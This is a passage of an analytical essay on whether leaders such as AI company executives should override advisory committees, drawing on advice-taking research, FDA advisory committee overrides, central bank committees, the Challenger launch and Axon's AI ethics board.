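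Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form a view of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This is a particular problem for cautious advisers, because their advice can be good and still look wrong. If releasing an unsafe model is ten times as bad as withholding a safe one, a committee member is right to oppose releasing a model that has a 20% chance of being unsafe. But if the officer releases such models anyway, about four in five will turn out fine, and the member's objections to those will look like false alarms. If the officer follows the advice, nobody learns whether the model was safe.

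Discounting advice can be reasonable. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, accepts that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that they bring habits formed outside the laboratory, where too much trust can be dangerous. Laboratory advisers usually have no reason to mislead anyone, unlike the advisers in the cheap-talk models.

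The experiments also leave out much of the relationship between an officer and a committee. Bailey and colleagues organized their analysis around an earlier review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal, which treats contact between judge and adviser, from anonymous messages to meetings in person, as a separate influence. Most of the studies were anonymous, so Bailey and colleagues could not measure the effect of contact. An officer who has to keep working with the advisers may find it harder to ignore them than an anonymous participant does.

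### What accountability does to judgment

An officer might take advice more seriously if someone will later demand an explanation. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People reason more self-critically when they know in advance that they must justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. They tend to drift toward the audience's opinion if they know it. They also tend to look for reasons why they were right if they learn that they must explain themselves only after committing to a position.

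The timing of board review therefore matters. A chief executive who must explain an override to independent directors before the release has a reason to look for flaws in the argument. If the directors ask only after an accident, the chief executive has more reason to defend the decision than to examine it. Explaining the override early won't help much if the directors have already made clear that they want the product out by the end of the quarter.

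What the officer has to explain also matters. People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared the two in a 1992 experiment in which students decided how much more money to spend on a product that had done badly. Students who expected to be evaluated on their reasoning were less likely to keep putting money into the product than those who expected to be evaluated on the result. An AI developer that has already spent heavily on a model faces a similar temptation.

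Later evidence is more favorable to outcome accountability. Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, held a long forecasting tournament and reported in 2017 that forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods. Accountability for methods, however, led people to share more useful knowledge with others. Combining the two kept some of each advantage.

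Forecasters in a tournament learn the answers to many questions, so luck tends to even out. A release officer gets far less feedback. If an officer releases three models that each have an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, there is a 51% chance that all three are safe. In that case, a board that looked only at outcomes would see a clean record, even though each release was reckless at the 10-to-1 cost ratio. The board therefore has to examine the officer's reasoning, including the reasons for any override, and treat the outcome as one more piece of evidence.

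### Shared responsibility and harmful choices

Accountability can also weaken when several people share a decision. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Students who believed only they could hear it were more likely to get help, and quicker to do so, than those who believed four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Members of a release committee may likewise each assume someone else has checked the worrying test.

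Sharing responsibility can affect harmful acts as well as failures to help. Albert Bandura and colleagues (1975) asked students to set the strength of electric shocks that they wrongly believed other people would receive. The students chose stronger shocks when the result depended on several people's choices than when each was personally responsible.

An experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) bears more directly on releases that need two signatures, as at Anthropic. Two people chose between a fair and a selfish division of money, and the selfish one took effect only if both chose it. Either person could guarantee a fair result, yet people chose the selfish option more often than when deciding alone.

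Requiring two approvals can prevent harm even if each officer becomes less careful. Suppose an officer alone would approve a harmful release 20% of the time. If two officers decide independently, requiring both approvals lets more harmful releases through only if each officer's approval rate rises above about 45%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20. The company therefore needs to know how much less careful each officer becomes, which an experiment about small sums of money cannot measure.

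An officer with an advisory committee still makes the decision alone. To test whether advice weakens that officer's sense of responsibility, researchers would need an experiment in which one person hears a non-binding recommendation and then makes a choice that could harm outsiders.

Groups may also differ from individuals in how much risk they accept. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 126 results from 33 articles and found an overall shift toward risk. Lombardelli and colleagues describe older work in which discussion pushed groups further in the direction their members already leaned. If that is the mechanism, the members' initial views would matter more than the fact that they meet. A committee of safety researchers might become more cautious after a meeting, and a committee of product managers might become bolder.

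### From short games to AI releases

The Berkeley students played 36 rounds in about 90 minutes and saw their score after each one. An officer makes a few major release decisions a year and may never learn which were mistakes. The experimenters also gave the students a scoring rule, so they agreed on the goal, but nobody gives an officer and a committee an agreed cost ratio.

The stakes were also lower than in an AI release, since the students earned about $20 and could not hurt anyone outside the room. Higher stakes could make people read more carefully, but they also give an adviser more reason to slant the advice and an officer more reason to want a particular answer. Applying the 3-point gain at Princeton or the 27-point gain at LSE to AI releases would be a mistake.

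The evidence on unshared information probably carries over best to AI release decisions, at least in the direction of the effect. It comes from many studies, and experienced board members failed in much the same way as students. It is also well established that people discount advice, but most of the studies concern numerical estimates from anonymous advisers. The claim that groups outperform individuals needs the most care, because studies usually compare groups with an average individual, and none of the group experiments gave one person the power to override the rest.

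A closer test would give experienced staff the evaluation reports of older models whose later record is known. Half would decide alone and half after hearing a committee's advice. Suppose advice reduced the officers' error rate from 20.0% to 11.9%, as it did in the earlier example with equal costs. Researchers would need about 320 independent decisions under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer with four major releases a year would take about 160 years to make those 640 or so decisions.

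## Records of drug regulators and central banks

Drug regulators and central banks have made hundreds of decisions of this kind, though nobody randomly assigned those decisions to one arrangement or another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, asks committees of outside experts for advice that it is free to reject. Some central banks have replaced a single decision-maker with a voting committee, which allows a different comparison.

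### How the FDA uses its committees

FDA staff first review a company's data on a drug. For some drugs, the agency then convenes an advisory committee of physicians and scientists, with patient, community and industry representatives. By law, the meetings must be open to the public, with rare exceptions. The company and the FDA's reviewers both present their analyses, and members of the public can often speak. The committee usually votes on questions that the FDA has written, and members then explain their votes. An FDA official, usually someone below the commissioner, makes the decision.

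The FDA official hears from two groups of advisers, the agency's own reviewers and an outside committee, and the public can find out when the FDA overrides the committee. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is more like the reviewers than the committee, because its members work for the company and meet in private.

The FDA has a good deal of control over the advice it gets, since it chooses which drugs to refer to its advisers and how to word the question. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, it asked whether approval should wait for the results of further trials. The advisers voted to wait, but the FDA approved both drugs before the results were in.

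### How often the agency disagrees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted. The FDA went against the recommendation 22% of the time. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency was stricter than its advisers in 62 of these cases and looser in 21.

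The FDA disagreed with 13 of 27 votes on safety measures, such as a new warning label, and in 12 of those cases it did not take a step that the committee wanted. It disagreed with 70 of the other 349 votes, which were on products, and was stricter than the committee in 61 of them. In both groups, when the FDA disagreed, it usually left things as they were. Zhang suggested to BioWorld, a trade publication, that the FDA may have been protecting its credibility. The agency can also ask a company for another study, while a committee has to vote on the evidence in front of it. Of the 48 new products that the FDA turned down after a favorable vote, 29 later won approval, so many of these disagreements delayed approval rather than preventing it.

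An AI developer may not share the FDA's caution. A new drug stays off the market by default, but once a company has announced a launch date for a model, the default may be to release it.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, of which 219 included a vote on approving a new drug. It compares the votes with the FDA's actions after one year and again in November 2022.

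| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had gone the other way after one year | FDA had gone the other way by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 22 of 149 (15%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The later totals leave out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.)

One year after the committee votes, the FDA looks stricter than its advisers, having refused 22 drugs they supported and approved only eight they opposed. By 2022 it looks more lenient, having approved 20 drugs they opposed and refused five they supported. Approval typically came 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, and new evidence may have arrived in the meantime. An approval two years after a negative vote is often not an override, because the committee never saw the evidence behind the decision. The FDA held a second vote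 on only six drugs that had failed a first, and all six passed.

The override rate also depends on how a study treats tied votes. Daval and colleagues leave them out, whereas *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts them as disagreements. Anyone comparing two companies' override rates would first have to settle such definitions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA disagreed with its committees more often when their members were divided, as expected of an official who weighs votes sensibly. One of the FDA's two best-known overrides went against a narrow majority and the other against a nearly unanimous committee.

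### Eteplirsen, 2016

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Their muscles waste away because they lack a protein called dystrophin, and most patients die between their teens and their thirties. In 2016 there was no approved treatment in the United States. Sarepta Therapeutics had designed eteplirsen for about 13% of patients, to make their bodies produce a shortened form of dystrophin.

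The evidence for the drug was thin. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes a main study with 12 patients. Eight received the drug and four a placebo for 24 weeks, and then all 12 received the drug. The FDA had already rejected another drug for the same disease, after its developer tested it in 290 patients.

The advisers considered both ordinary and accelerated approval. Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that a drug helps patients. Accelerated approval requires only an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company must confirm the benefit later. *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug* (Brennan, 2016) reports votes of 7–3 against ordinary approval, with three abstentions, and 7–6 against accelerated approval. BioWorld gives the second vote as 8–5, but adds that one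 member said he had meant to vote for the drug, which would make it 7–6.

Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug center, decided to grant accelerated approval anyway, also overruling her own reviewers. One of them, Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the application, appealed in July 2016. They disagreed about whether the drug raised dystrophin enough. Unger accepted an average increase of about 0.3% of the normal level, but he thought patients would need 10% or more. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, Woodcock rejected a 10% minimum.

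Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* also quotes her on the need for flexibility, given a fatal disease in children, a very small group of patients, no other therapy and a drug that had been relatively safe so far. In terms of the cost ratio *k*, she thought a wrongful delay was unusually harmful. If refusing a drug that works is three times as bad as approving one that doesn't, *k* is 1/3, and approval is the better choice if the chance that the drug is useless is below 75%. But an FDA official cannot apply whatever ratio seems right, because the law sets the standard of evidence.

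An internal board under Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, heard the appeal. Its job was to check the process. In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, Borio (2016) told the commissioner, Robert Califf, that Woodcock's center had considered the relevant evidence and given Unger a proper hearing, so she recommended against sending the case back. The board still encouraged Califf to review the science himself or convene experts who could. He did neither. Califf had the power to reverse Woodcock's decision, but on 16 September he deferred to her, citing his own lack of technical expertise. The FDA announced the approval three days later.

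Unger had also complained about Woodcock's role before the decision. BioPharma Dive reported that she had held six to 12 meetings with patient groups very early in the review, and that senior staff believed her involvement had discouraged scientific debate. If they were right, Woodcock had weakened her staff's advice before overriding it. The outside committee was less exposed to this pressure, although Woodcock attended its meeting and warned of the harm of failing to approve a drug that might work.

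Sarepta did not complete the required confirmatory trial on time. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Peter Stein, who headed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, pointed this out while granting the company's appeal for a similar drug, golodirsen. The first override had thus become an argument in the golodirsen case, where Unger had objected to approval on the same unproven marker, this time with risks of infection and kidney damage.

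Eteplirsen remains on the market, and it is still unclear how much it helps. *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy* describes a later trial in which 79 boys took the drug for 96 weeks. They lost walking ability and lung function more slowly than comparable patients in older records. But the trial's own untreated group had different mutations, so a direct comparison was unsuitable, and dystrophin stayed below 1% of normal.

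### Aducanumab, 2021

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab removes deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. The company stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Biogen later analyzed more complete data and found that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo in one trial but had done no better in the other.

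The FDA asked its advisory committee to review the drug in November 2020. The committee voted on whether the successful trial, viewed on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The committee also voted on whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence, given the other results. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA's statistical reviewer opposed approval.

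On 7 June 2021 the FDA's drug center, then headed by Patrizia Cavazzoni, granted accelerated approval, saying that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. The agency had not asked the committee about approval on that basis, and had told members at the meeting that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate. The FDA therefore approved the drug on a different case from the one the committee had voted against. That difference is a weak defense of the agency, because it could have reconvened the committee to ask about the new case.

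Three committee members, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days. Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, had also sat on the eteplirsen panel and questioned the evidence for that drug. He later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. His experience is relevant to the study's interpretation, though the votes it counts are public.

Woodcock, by then acting commissioner, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate the FDA's contacts with Biogen. A congressional staff report in December 2022 criticized their collaboration as unusually close and found that the agency had failed to document some of its meetings. By then Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, so few people took the drug. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory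 trial, citing its business priorities.

The outcome seems to vindicate the committee only in part. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, and in 2023 a committee voted 6–0 that the trial confirmed a benefit. The FDA's theory about amyloid may have been partly right even though its evidence on aducanumab was poor. The abandoned trial will not show whether aducanumab itself worked.

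Both overrides gave the drug's maker less reason to hurry with the trial that would show whether the decision was correct, because it could already sell the drug. A refusal gives a company more reason to run such a trial, since it usually needs better data to apply again.

### Fewer meetings in 2025 and 2026

The FDA was already consulting its committees less often before 2025. The meetings that Daval and colleagues counted fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reports 38 meetings across all the agency's committees in 2024 and 14 in 2025, with a 72% drop in meetings about drugs.

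Some of this was deliberate. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the drug center, said that the agency "would like to get away" from panels that vote on individual drugs. He considered the panels redundant and a great deal of work for both sides, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Critics replied that the change would shield decisions from public scrutiny. Califf, the commissioner under President Biden, had also pushed for fewer votes, and some staff told STAT that meetings had sometimes served as political cover, which is much the same objection Hamilton made to councils.

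The agency also used hand-picked expert panels. Marty Makary, the commissioner until May 2026, said one such panel was the basis for removing warnings from menopausal hormone treatments. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether these panels comply with the federal law on advisory committees. An officer who can choose between a standing committee and a panel assembled for the occasion can pick whichever is more likely to give the advice the officer wants.

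In 2025 the FDA went against its committees in three of seven cases, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. That rate is much higher than before, but seven cases is a very small sample. Three or more disagreements in seven would occur about 4% of the time if the true rate were still 12%, and about 18% of the time if it were the 22% that Zhang and colleagues measured.

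FDA drug advisory committees resumed meeting on 30 April 2026 after a nine-month gap. McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, reports that cancer advisers voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7–1 for another, so advisers were still formally voting on individual products despite Tidmarsh's plan.

Two July meetings under new leadership are more informative. At one, the committee voted 10–3 in favor of Replimune's melanoma treatment, which the FDA had rejected twice and whose data its reviewers had called "not interpretable". BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust after Makary* quotes a former FDA reviewer who expected a third rejection because he thought the agency had already made up its mind. The FDA approved the treatment a week after the vote, according to BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm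 for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*. The vote may well have changed the decision, but the new leaders may also have wanted to approve the treatment anyway and been glad of the support.

A day before the Replimune vote, the same committee voted 9–3 against Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the FDA later rejected it. The agency had first rejected the therapy in 2025, after a senior official reportedly canceled a planned committee meeting, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*. By canceling a meeting, an officer can avoid having to override the committee's vote.

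Whether the recovery will last depends partly on who runs the FDA, because the influence of its committees can change with each appointment even if the law keeps them in place. Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, reported on 1 December that Sara Brenner would replace Kyle Diamantas, who had taken over from Makary as acting commissioner in May.

### From one governor to a committee

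Central banks set interest rates, and a few long left that decision to one person. New Zealand was the clearest example. Its 1989 central bank law made the governor alone responsible for meeting an inflation target agreed with the finance minister, and a governor who performed inadequately could lose the job. The economist Lars Svensson recommended a committee in an official 2001 review, but the government kept the single governor.

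In April 2019, under a 2018 law, New Zealand moved interest-rate decisions from the central bank's governor alone to a committee of up to seven members, including outsiders. The government argued that a committee would bring more knowledge and more points of view, make policy depend less on one person, and match the practice of most other central banks. The members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't, with the governor breaking ties. In August 2025 they split 4–2 over how far to cut the rate, a disagreement that would not have appeared in an announcement by a governor deciding alone.

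Israel also moved from a single decision-maker to a committee. Under its old law, the central bank governor took advice from senior officials and then decided alone, which is close to the arrangement at OpenAI. A 2010 law created a six-member monetary committee, with three members from outside the bank, and it started work in 2011. The committee decides by majority, and the governor breaks ties. Stanley Fischer, the governor at the time, supported the reform even though it reduced his own power. Officials again argued that such an important decision should not depend on one person and that other advanced economies used committees.

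Canada kept legal authority with the central bank's governor, but in practice a Governing Council of the governor and deputy governors has decided by consensus since the 1990s.

| Country | Who has legal authority | How the bank decides |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, before 2019 | Governor | Governor, with staff advice |
| New Zealand, since 2019 | Committee | Consensus, or a vote if that fails |
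| Israel, before 2011 | Governor | Governor, with staff advice |
| Israel, since 2011 | Committee | Majority vote |
| Canada | Governor | Consensus of the Governing Council |

The governor of the Bank of Canada could legally ignore its Governing Council, but doing so would break with decades of practice, so much of the real authority may lie with the council. The council decides by consensus, which also hides members' initial disagreements. Since 2023, following advice from the International Monetary Fund, the bank has published a summary of each deliberation, but the summaries do not attribute views to individuals.

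AI developers could easily copy one rule from Canada's central bank. If the finance minister and the governor of the Bank of Canada cannot resolve a disagreement over policy, the minister can issue a directive that the governor must follow. The directive must be written and specific, and the government must publish it. No minister has ever issued one. Under a similar rule, an AI developer's chief executive could override the safety advisers, but only with a specific written order that is made public.

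There is less evidence about the results of these arrangements than there are reasons given for choosing them. After the pandemic, inflation peaked at 7.3% in New Zealand, 8.1% in Canada and about 5.4% in Israel. These figures don't show which of the three arrangements worked best, because the countries also differed in energy supplies, exchange rates and housing costs. New Zealand's committee was less than a year old when the pandemic began, so comparing inflation before and after the reform would mostly measure the effects of the pandemic.

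In *Too Many Cooks?* (2008), Helge Berger and Volker Nitsch compared more than 30 countries between 1960 and 2006. They found that inflation was lowest when the decision-making group had about seven to ten members, and higher with very large groups or very small ones, including single governors. The result for single governors agrees with the laboratory games in which student groups set interest rates better than individuals did.

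But governments choose the size of their central bank committees, and a government that cares about stable prices may both design its committee well and keep inflation down in other ways. Low inflation is also an incomplete measure of good decisions, since a bank can achieve it by causing too much unemployment. And these committees make the decisions themselves, so a company that appoints seven advisers to a chief executive who rarely listens to them should not expect the result that Berger and Nitsch found.

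An interest rate decision is also easier to correct than an AI release, because a central bank can change the rate at its next meeting, usually within two months.

### Agreement is not accuracy

By November 2022, the FDA's actions agreed with 88% of the advisory committee votes that Daval and colleagues could classify. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because both the committees and the FDA favor most drugs. On new drugs, committees voted yes 71% of the time and the FDA approved 78%. Independent decisions at those rates would agree in 62% of cases, well below the observed 88%. This agreement does not show that the advice caused the decisions. Daval and colleagues mention that advisers may predict what the FDA was already going to do, or that the agency may organize a committee in a way that favors the answer it wants.

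Even if advice had caused every agreement, the rate would not measure how often anyone was right. Take the five-member committee whose majority is right 83.7% of the time, and three officers who each override 12% of its recommendations:

- An officer who overrides only mistaken recommendations is right 95.7% of the time.
- An officer who picks the overrides at random is right 75.6% of the time.
- An officer who overrides only correct recommendations is right 71.7% of the time.

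All three agree with the committee exactly as often as the FDA does, so outsiders could not tell them apart if a company reported only an 88% agreement rate.

The choice of cases also distorts the record of how often the FDA and its committees disagree. The FDA tends to convene a committee when an application raises a scientific problem it wants to discuss. Suppose 80 of 100 drugs are easy to judge and 20 are hard, and the agency and a committee would disagree on 1% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. They would disagree on 4.8% of drugs if the committee reviewed all of them, but on 20% if it reviewed only the hard ones, even though neither side had changed its judgment.

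For the same reason, comparing drugs that went to a committee with drugs that did not is a poor test of committees. Referred drugs would probably cause more trouble later even if the advice were excellent, because they were more doubtful from the start. But it is unclear how consistently the FDA refers the hard cases. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, and RAPS reports that researchers have questioned whether the agency has stable criteria for referral. If the FDA had kept referring only the hardest cases, its disagreement with committees should have risen as referrals fell, but Daval and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant. Perhaps the FDA also avoided committees that it expected to oppose it.

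OpenAI's rules require its advisers to review every covered deployment, including the easy ones. Its override rate should therefore be lower than the FDA's, even if its chief executive is no more willing to follow advice than FDA officials are.

### Telling good overrides from bad ones

To judge an override, an outsider would need to know what the committee and the officer believed beforehand and what happened afterward. Recording their beliefs would take little effort. Each adviser could write down a probability that the model is unsafe, and the officer could do the same and give a reason for any disagreement. The record should note which evidence each side had seen, so that nobody mistakes a later decision based on new evidence for an override.

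The second part needs a definition of failure written before the release, such as a certain kind of incident within 18 months, and someone outside the company to apply it. Decisions that followed the advice need the same assessment. A 30% failure rate among overrides is strong evidence against them only if decisions that followed the advice, after equally divided votes and on equally risky models, fail less often.

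This information comes mostly from releases. Researchers can follow patients who take eteplirsen, for example. When an officer holds back a model that the committee would have released, the best available evidence may come from a competitor's release of a comparable model, or from the company's own later release with stronger safeguards. Both are imperfect evidence, because the safeguards or the users differ as well as the release date.

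The standard also depends on the direction of the override. If a wrong release does 10 times as much harm as a wrong delay, releasing against advice is worthwhile only if the officer is right in more than 10 of every 11 cases, while holding back against advice is worthwhile if the officer is right in more than one of 11. Combining both kinds of override in a single success rate would make a reckless officer look better than a cautious one.

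Even a regulator accumulates this evidence slowly. In the earlier example with equal costs, the careful officer's overrides were right 63% of the time. It would take about 110 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish that officer from one who overrides by coin toss, at the usual standards of statistical testing. Daval and colleagues found only 25 disagreements over new drugs in 12 years of meetings. For some of the most disputed drugs, including eteplirsen, the outcome is still in doubt.

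## Cases in which leaders went against their advisers

AI developers have made too few release decisions for anyone to estimate how often overrides go wrong. Detailed accounts of individual decisions can still show how a leader comes to act against advice and who finds out about it. The best-documented case is a space launch where the officials in charge did not know that anyone had objected.

### The Challenger launch, 1986

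NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986, with seven people aboard. The forecast temperature at launch, about 26°F (−3°C), worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly.

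The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the evening before the launch from sworn testimony. In a teleconference with NASA, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-ring seals reached 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous launch. On that flight, more gas had leaked past the main seals than on any other. But gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, admitted he could not quantify the danger. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's program manager for the boosters, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

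Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, thought that the data did not support a 53-degree limit and that such a limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. In an earlier call, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, so the two sides also had very different ideas of how long a delay would last.

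Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realized they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then decided to recommend launching. According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favor of it. When the teleconference resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

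Boisjoly told the commission that managers had every right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves. He was troubled that engineers, who normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, had to prove that night that it wasn't. Lund agreed and said he had noticed the reversal only days later.

The earlier formula for release decisions implies that if losing the crew is 1,000 times as bad as postponing the launch, NASA should launch only when the probability of disaster is below about 0.1%, so a serious doubt is enough to postpone. A manager who launches unless the engineers are 95% sure of a disaster is acting as if a postponement were 19 times as bad as losing the crew.

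Thiokol's objections did not reach the officials with authority over the launch. Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's space flight office; Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program; the launch director; and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of them. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, confirmed that he had decided not to pass the objections on, although his deputy had advised him to warn Aldrich. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the weather where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level because the launch would break no written rule on temperature.

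Moore and Aldrich did not think they were overriding anyone. The override had taken place at the contractor, and the paperwork they had seen certified the boosters as ready without mentioning the O-rings. OpenAI's leaders could similarly be unaware of objections within the Safety Advisory Group, because the chair gives the group's recommendation and the published rules do not require a record of dissent.

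Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. The commission concluded that the launch would very probably not have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts. After the accident, the launch director said he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F, but hindsight made it much easier to be sure of that.

Participants disagree about why Thiokol changed its recommendation. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed it at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, but Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment. Mason said the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

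The commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal, mostly while following the rules. Some of the commission's evidence fits her account. After a seal failed on a 1985 flight, NASA formally restricted further launches, but Mulloy waived the restriction six times in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing.

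The two explanations imply different remedies. If commercial pressure changed the recommendation, advisers need protection from the people who want to launch. If everyone had grown used to the damage, even well-protected advisers might have missed its importance. In that case, NASA needed somebody who had not watched the earlier flights succeed.

### Axon's Taser drones, 2022

Axon sells body cameras and Tasers to police. In 2021 it told its AI Ethics Board, a group of outside experts, that it planned a drone-mounted Taser for police. The board could only advise, and Axon had both followed and rejected its advice before. It had kept facial recognition off its body cameras in 2019 and abided by the board's objection to software that collected social media data, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022).

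*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the board's account of what happened next. The nine board members who resigned wrote it with staff of the Policing Project at New York University. The board spent more than a year on the proposal and narrowed it to a small pilot in which police would use the drone where they might otherwise use a gun. It also designed safeguards, such as a lock that would prevent the Taser from firing until a supervisor approved. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, even assuming Axon adopted every safeguard.

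The four members in the minority pointed out that US police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. They thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a pilot in a few cities. The majority took the possible benefit seriously but doubted that police departments would follow the rules, partly because officers who break them rarely pay damages themselves. They also expected a successful pilot to lead to sales to badly run departments.

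Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasons to the company, chief executive Rick Smith announced a much broader plan. Just after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, he said Axon would develop Taser drones for use against mass shooters in schools. The board had never evaluated the use of these drones in schools, and Axon told board members about the plan only shortly before going public. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). As with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the decision-maker acted on a different question from the one the advisers had voted on.

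Smith called for "a robust public discussion" of how to introduce the drones ethically, as quoted in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022). He later acknowledged that he had moved quickly, but told Police Magazine that the school drone was "an idea, not a product" and that the delivery date he had mentioned was not a real timeline. He also denied that Axon was trying to profit from recent shootings, according to Security Magazine. There is a good case for a public debate before a company builds a weapon, but Smith could have asked for one without announcing that Axon had started development, and he could have told the public how his own advisers had voted.

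Nine members resigned on 6 June, four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only". They had expected that Axon might run the pilot against their advice, so they had specified the controls it would need. They resigned because Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and had embraced the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

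Axon paused the project the same day. In AP's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022), Smith credited the public discussion with giving him a deeper appreciation of the issues. The timing suggests that the resignations also mattered, and perhaps achieved what the vote had not. But members can resign only once, and in September 2022 Axon introduced a less independent body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which was led by one of Axon's own executive vice presidents and advised on a limited number of products a year. The Markup found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

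Axon did not abandon the idea of a Taser drone. In April 2023 it wrote that it saw long-term opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. In September 2023 it still had no Taser drone for sale.

Some of Axon's shareholders also objected. The Jubitz Family Foundation proposed that the company stop developing the drones, and complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice either. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. If the estimate is even roughly right, the pilot that the board rejected might have saved lives. Without a pilot, there was no evidence to show whether the majority's advice was correct.

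### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on well-being. Hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The proposal was for a new feature rather than a new model.

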